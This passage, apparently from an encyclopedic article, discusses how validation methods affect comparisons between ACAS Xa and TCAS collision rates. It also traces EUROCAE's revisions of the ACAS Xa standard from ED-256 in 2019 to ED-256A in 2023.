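The choice of method also affects the European results. According to Stroeve, EUROCONTROL added altimeter errors afterwards in its 2022 validation, as the FAA did in 2018. Suppose, for illustration, that this method showed 20% fewer NMACs with ACAS Xa than with TCAS, and that the true numbers were 20% higher for ACAS Xa and 8% higher for TCAS, as in Stroeve's encounters with changes of vertical rate. ACAS Xa would then have only about 11% fewer NMACs than TCAS. The true correction depends on the mix of encounters and could be much smaller, since straight paths needed none.

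### Revisions after the first standard

The accepted logic changed after 2018. EUROCAE's *ED-256 Ch. 1 MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* (2019) corrected requirements and tests after the first manufacturers to implement the standard found problems. Comments during the consultation led to further proposals, which EASA and the FAA asked EUROCAE to include.

The version that EUROCONTROL validated in 2022 contained Change Proposal 1 (CP1). EUROCAE's *ED-256A* (2023) brought the 2019 corrections into the main text and added change proposals from early implementations and from work on other ACAS X variants. CP1 was probably among these proposals, since EUROCONTROL had recommended accepting the system with that change.

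Stroeve's examples use this 2023 revision, so it was still sensitive to sensor errors and slow pilots. The standard leaves out the cost function, so comparing the 2018 and 2023 texts would not show whether the developers had changed a cost. A difference between the two sets of tables would show that something in the optimisation had changed, but it could come from either the costs or the aircraft model.
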